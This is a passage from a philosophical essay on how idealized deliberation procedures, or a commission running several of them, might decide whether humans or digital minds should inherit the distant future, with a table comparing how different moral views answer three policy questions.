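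The anti-realist can reply that some preferences matter too much to compromise on. A father need not split the difference with someone who would prefer his daughter dead. She can add that a duty to compromise would itself rest on a value, which people may or may not share. This position is consistent, but it is easier for an individual to accept than for a government. Carlsmith is writing about how one person should live, whereas a verdict on succession would bind billions of people, many of whom would have chosen a different idealized adviser.

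Being open about a procedure's assumptions helps critics see what to dispute. Suppose a panel is told to disregard loyalty to humanity, because the organizers consider it a prejudice, and then concludes that digital minds should inherit the distant galaxies. Calling this the finding of an impartial panel makes it sound like a discovery, whereas disclosing the instruction and the reason for it lets critics argue about whether the loyalty is a prejudice without having to accuse anyone of rigging the result.

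### Hoping for convergence

The choice of procedure would matter less if every reasonable procedure eventually reached the same conclusion. Starting points, reading lists and voting rules might affect how long the deliberators take but not what they conclude. Nobody would then need to prove that one procedure was better than the rest.

The evidence for this hope is slight. In the part of *Better Futures* they wrote together, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider whether most people will come to agree on the right values and act on them. People could instead all converge on a mistake, or converge on the truth and be too selfish to act on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't think we can rely on this going well by default, and they give an important role to trade between people whose values still differ.

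This caution applies especially to succession. Two deliberators could agree that happiness is good, cruelty is bad and promises matter, and still disagree about whether a new happy life makes up for the absence of a human one. This disagreement, like the one between classical and negative utilitarians, hardly matters until someone has the power to fill galaxies with new lives.

Some people argue that we should act as if all good idealization procedures converge on one answer, even though they may not. If they do, a person who ignores them misses that answer. If they don't, no answer is better than the others, so she loses nothing by following whichever procedure she chooses. This argument works best for someone with few convictions. A minister who has never thought about digital minds can gain a lot from reflection and has little to give up. But if the procedures don't converge, a grandmother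 who firmly wants a human future could lose that conviction to a procedure with no special authority and gain no better answer in return.

Some questions can have a robust answer even if deliberators don't agree on everything. Carlsmith expects very few of his possible idealized selves to devote themselves to eating bricks or producing helium, however much they differ about other things. He also points out that people who can't agree on a voting system may all reject one under which everyone loses horribly. Many kinds of deliberators might likewise reject a future of unfeeling machines pursuing a pointless goal, even if they never agree on who should inherit the future instead.

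But the value of agreement among procedures depends on how the procedures are selected. Suppose six of nine available procedures favour digital heirs, but all six add up welfare and differ only in how they imagine the judge. If they count as one procedure, support for digital heirs falls from six out of nine to one out of four. A defender of humanity could likewise inflate support for human heirs by counting six slightly different panels of loyal parents as separate procedures.

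### Running several procedures

Since no single procedure is above dispute, a commission could run several and publish where their results differ. It would have no real ideal observers to consult, so it would have to use citizens' panels, groups of philosophers and AI models of deliberation, each of which would only approximate its ideal.

Asking about particular policies would be more informative than asking who should inherit the future. The table shows how four judges might answer three questions, assuming that digital minds can feel and can use resources much more efficiently than humans.

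| Judge | May we create minds that only suffer? | Must we reserve resources for living people? | Should happy digital minds fill distant galaxies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up everyone's welfare | No | No | Yes |
| Cares only about preventing suffering | No | No | No, if any might suffer |
| Holds a strict person-affecting view | No objection | Yes | No reason to |
| Is fully informed and loyal to humanity | No | Yes | Depends on how far the loyalty reaches |

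The disagreements in the last two columns show what people would need to argue about. Whether to reserve resources depends largely on whether living people have claims that a larger benefit to others can't override. The question about distant galaxies depends on whether the fact that a life would be happy is itself a reason to create it. Neither dispute is about whether machines can feel, so the commission could tell the public that even a perfect consciousness test wouldn't resolve either one.

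In the first column, a strict person-affecting judge doesn't object to creating miserable minds, because on her view never existing would not have been better for them, though she would want to relieve their suffering once they existed. Most people would take this as a sign that the view is wrong, and many philosophers who like the view add an exception for miserable lives. The commission could exclude the strict version too, but it would then be using its own moral judgment to decide which procedures count, and it should say so.

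Someone also has to choose the commission's list. If officials choose it, they can limit it to procedures that keep them in charge. If AI companies choose it, they may prefer procedures likely to favor what they are building. Letting each side nominate half the list is fairer, but each will nominate procedures it expects to favor its own side, so the final tally will mostly reflect the nominations. Digital minds that don't yet exist can't nominate anything. Using an ideal procedure to choose the list is circular, like using a voting system to elect itself.

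The commission could limit the damage by publishing no tally. It could instead publish each procedure's instructions, the procedures it left out and why, and forecasts of all the verdicts, written before the deliberation began. If the forecasts were all right, readers would know that the deliberation had added little to the design. If some were wrong, readers could look for the argument or fact that had changed the deliberators' minds. The commission could also report the smallest change that would reverse each verdict, such as the weight of about 800 on human welfare that reversed the total view's choice between the human and digital futures.

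Outsiders would need to be able to repeat the exercise, especially if an AI system simulates the deliberators, because its maker may have a large financial interest in the verdict. Several teams could run the same instructions on systems from different companies, though the companies might share an interest in a verdict that favors digital heirs, and their systems might share much of their training.

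Finally, the commission has to decide what happens while the procedures disagree. If nothing may change until they agree, humans stay in charge, possibly forever. If distant galaxies belong to whoever reaches them first, machines will probably get them, because machines don't need air, food or a return trip.
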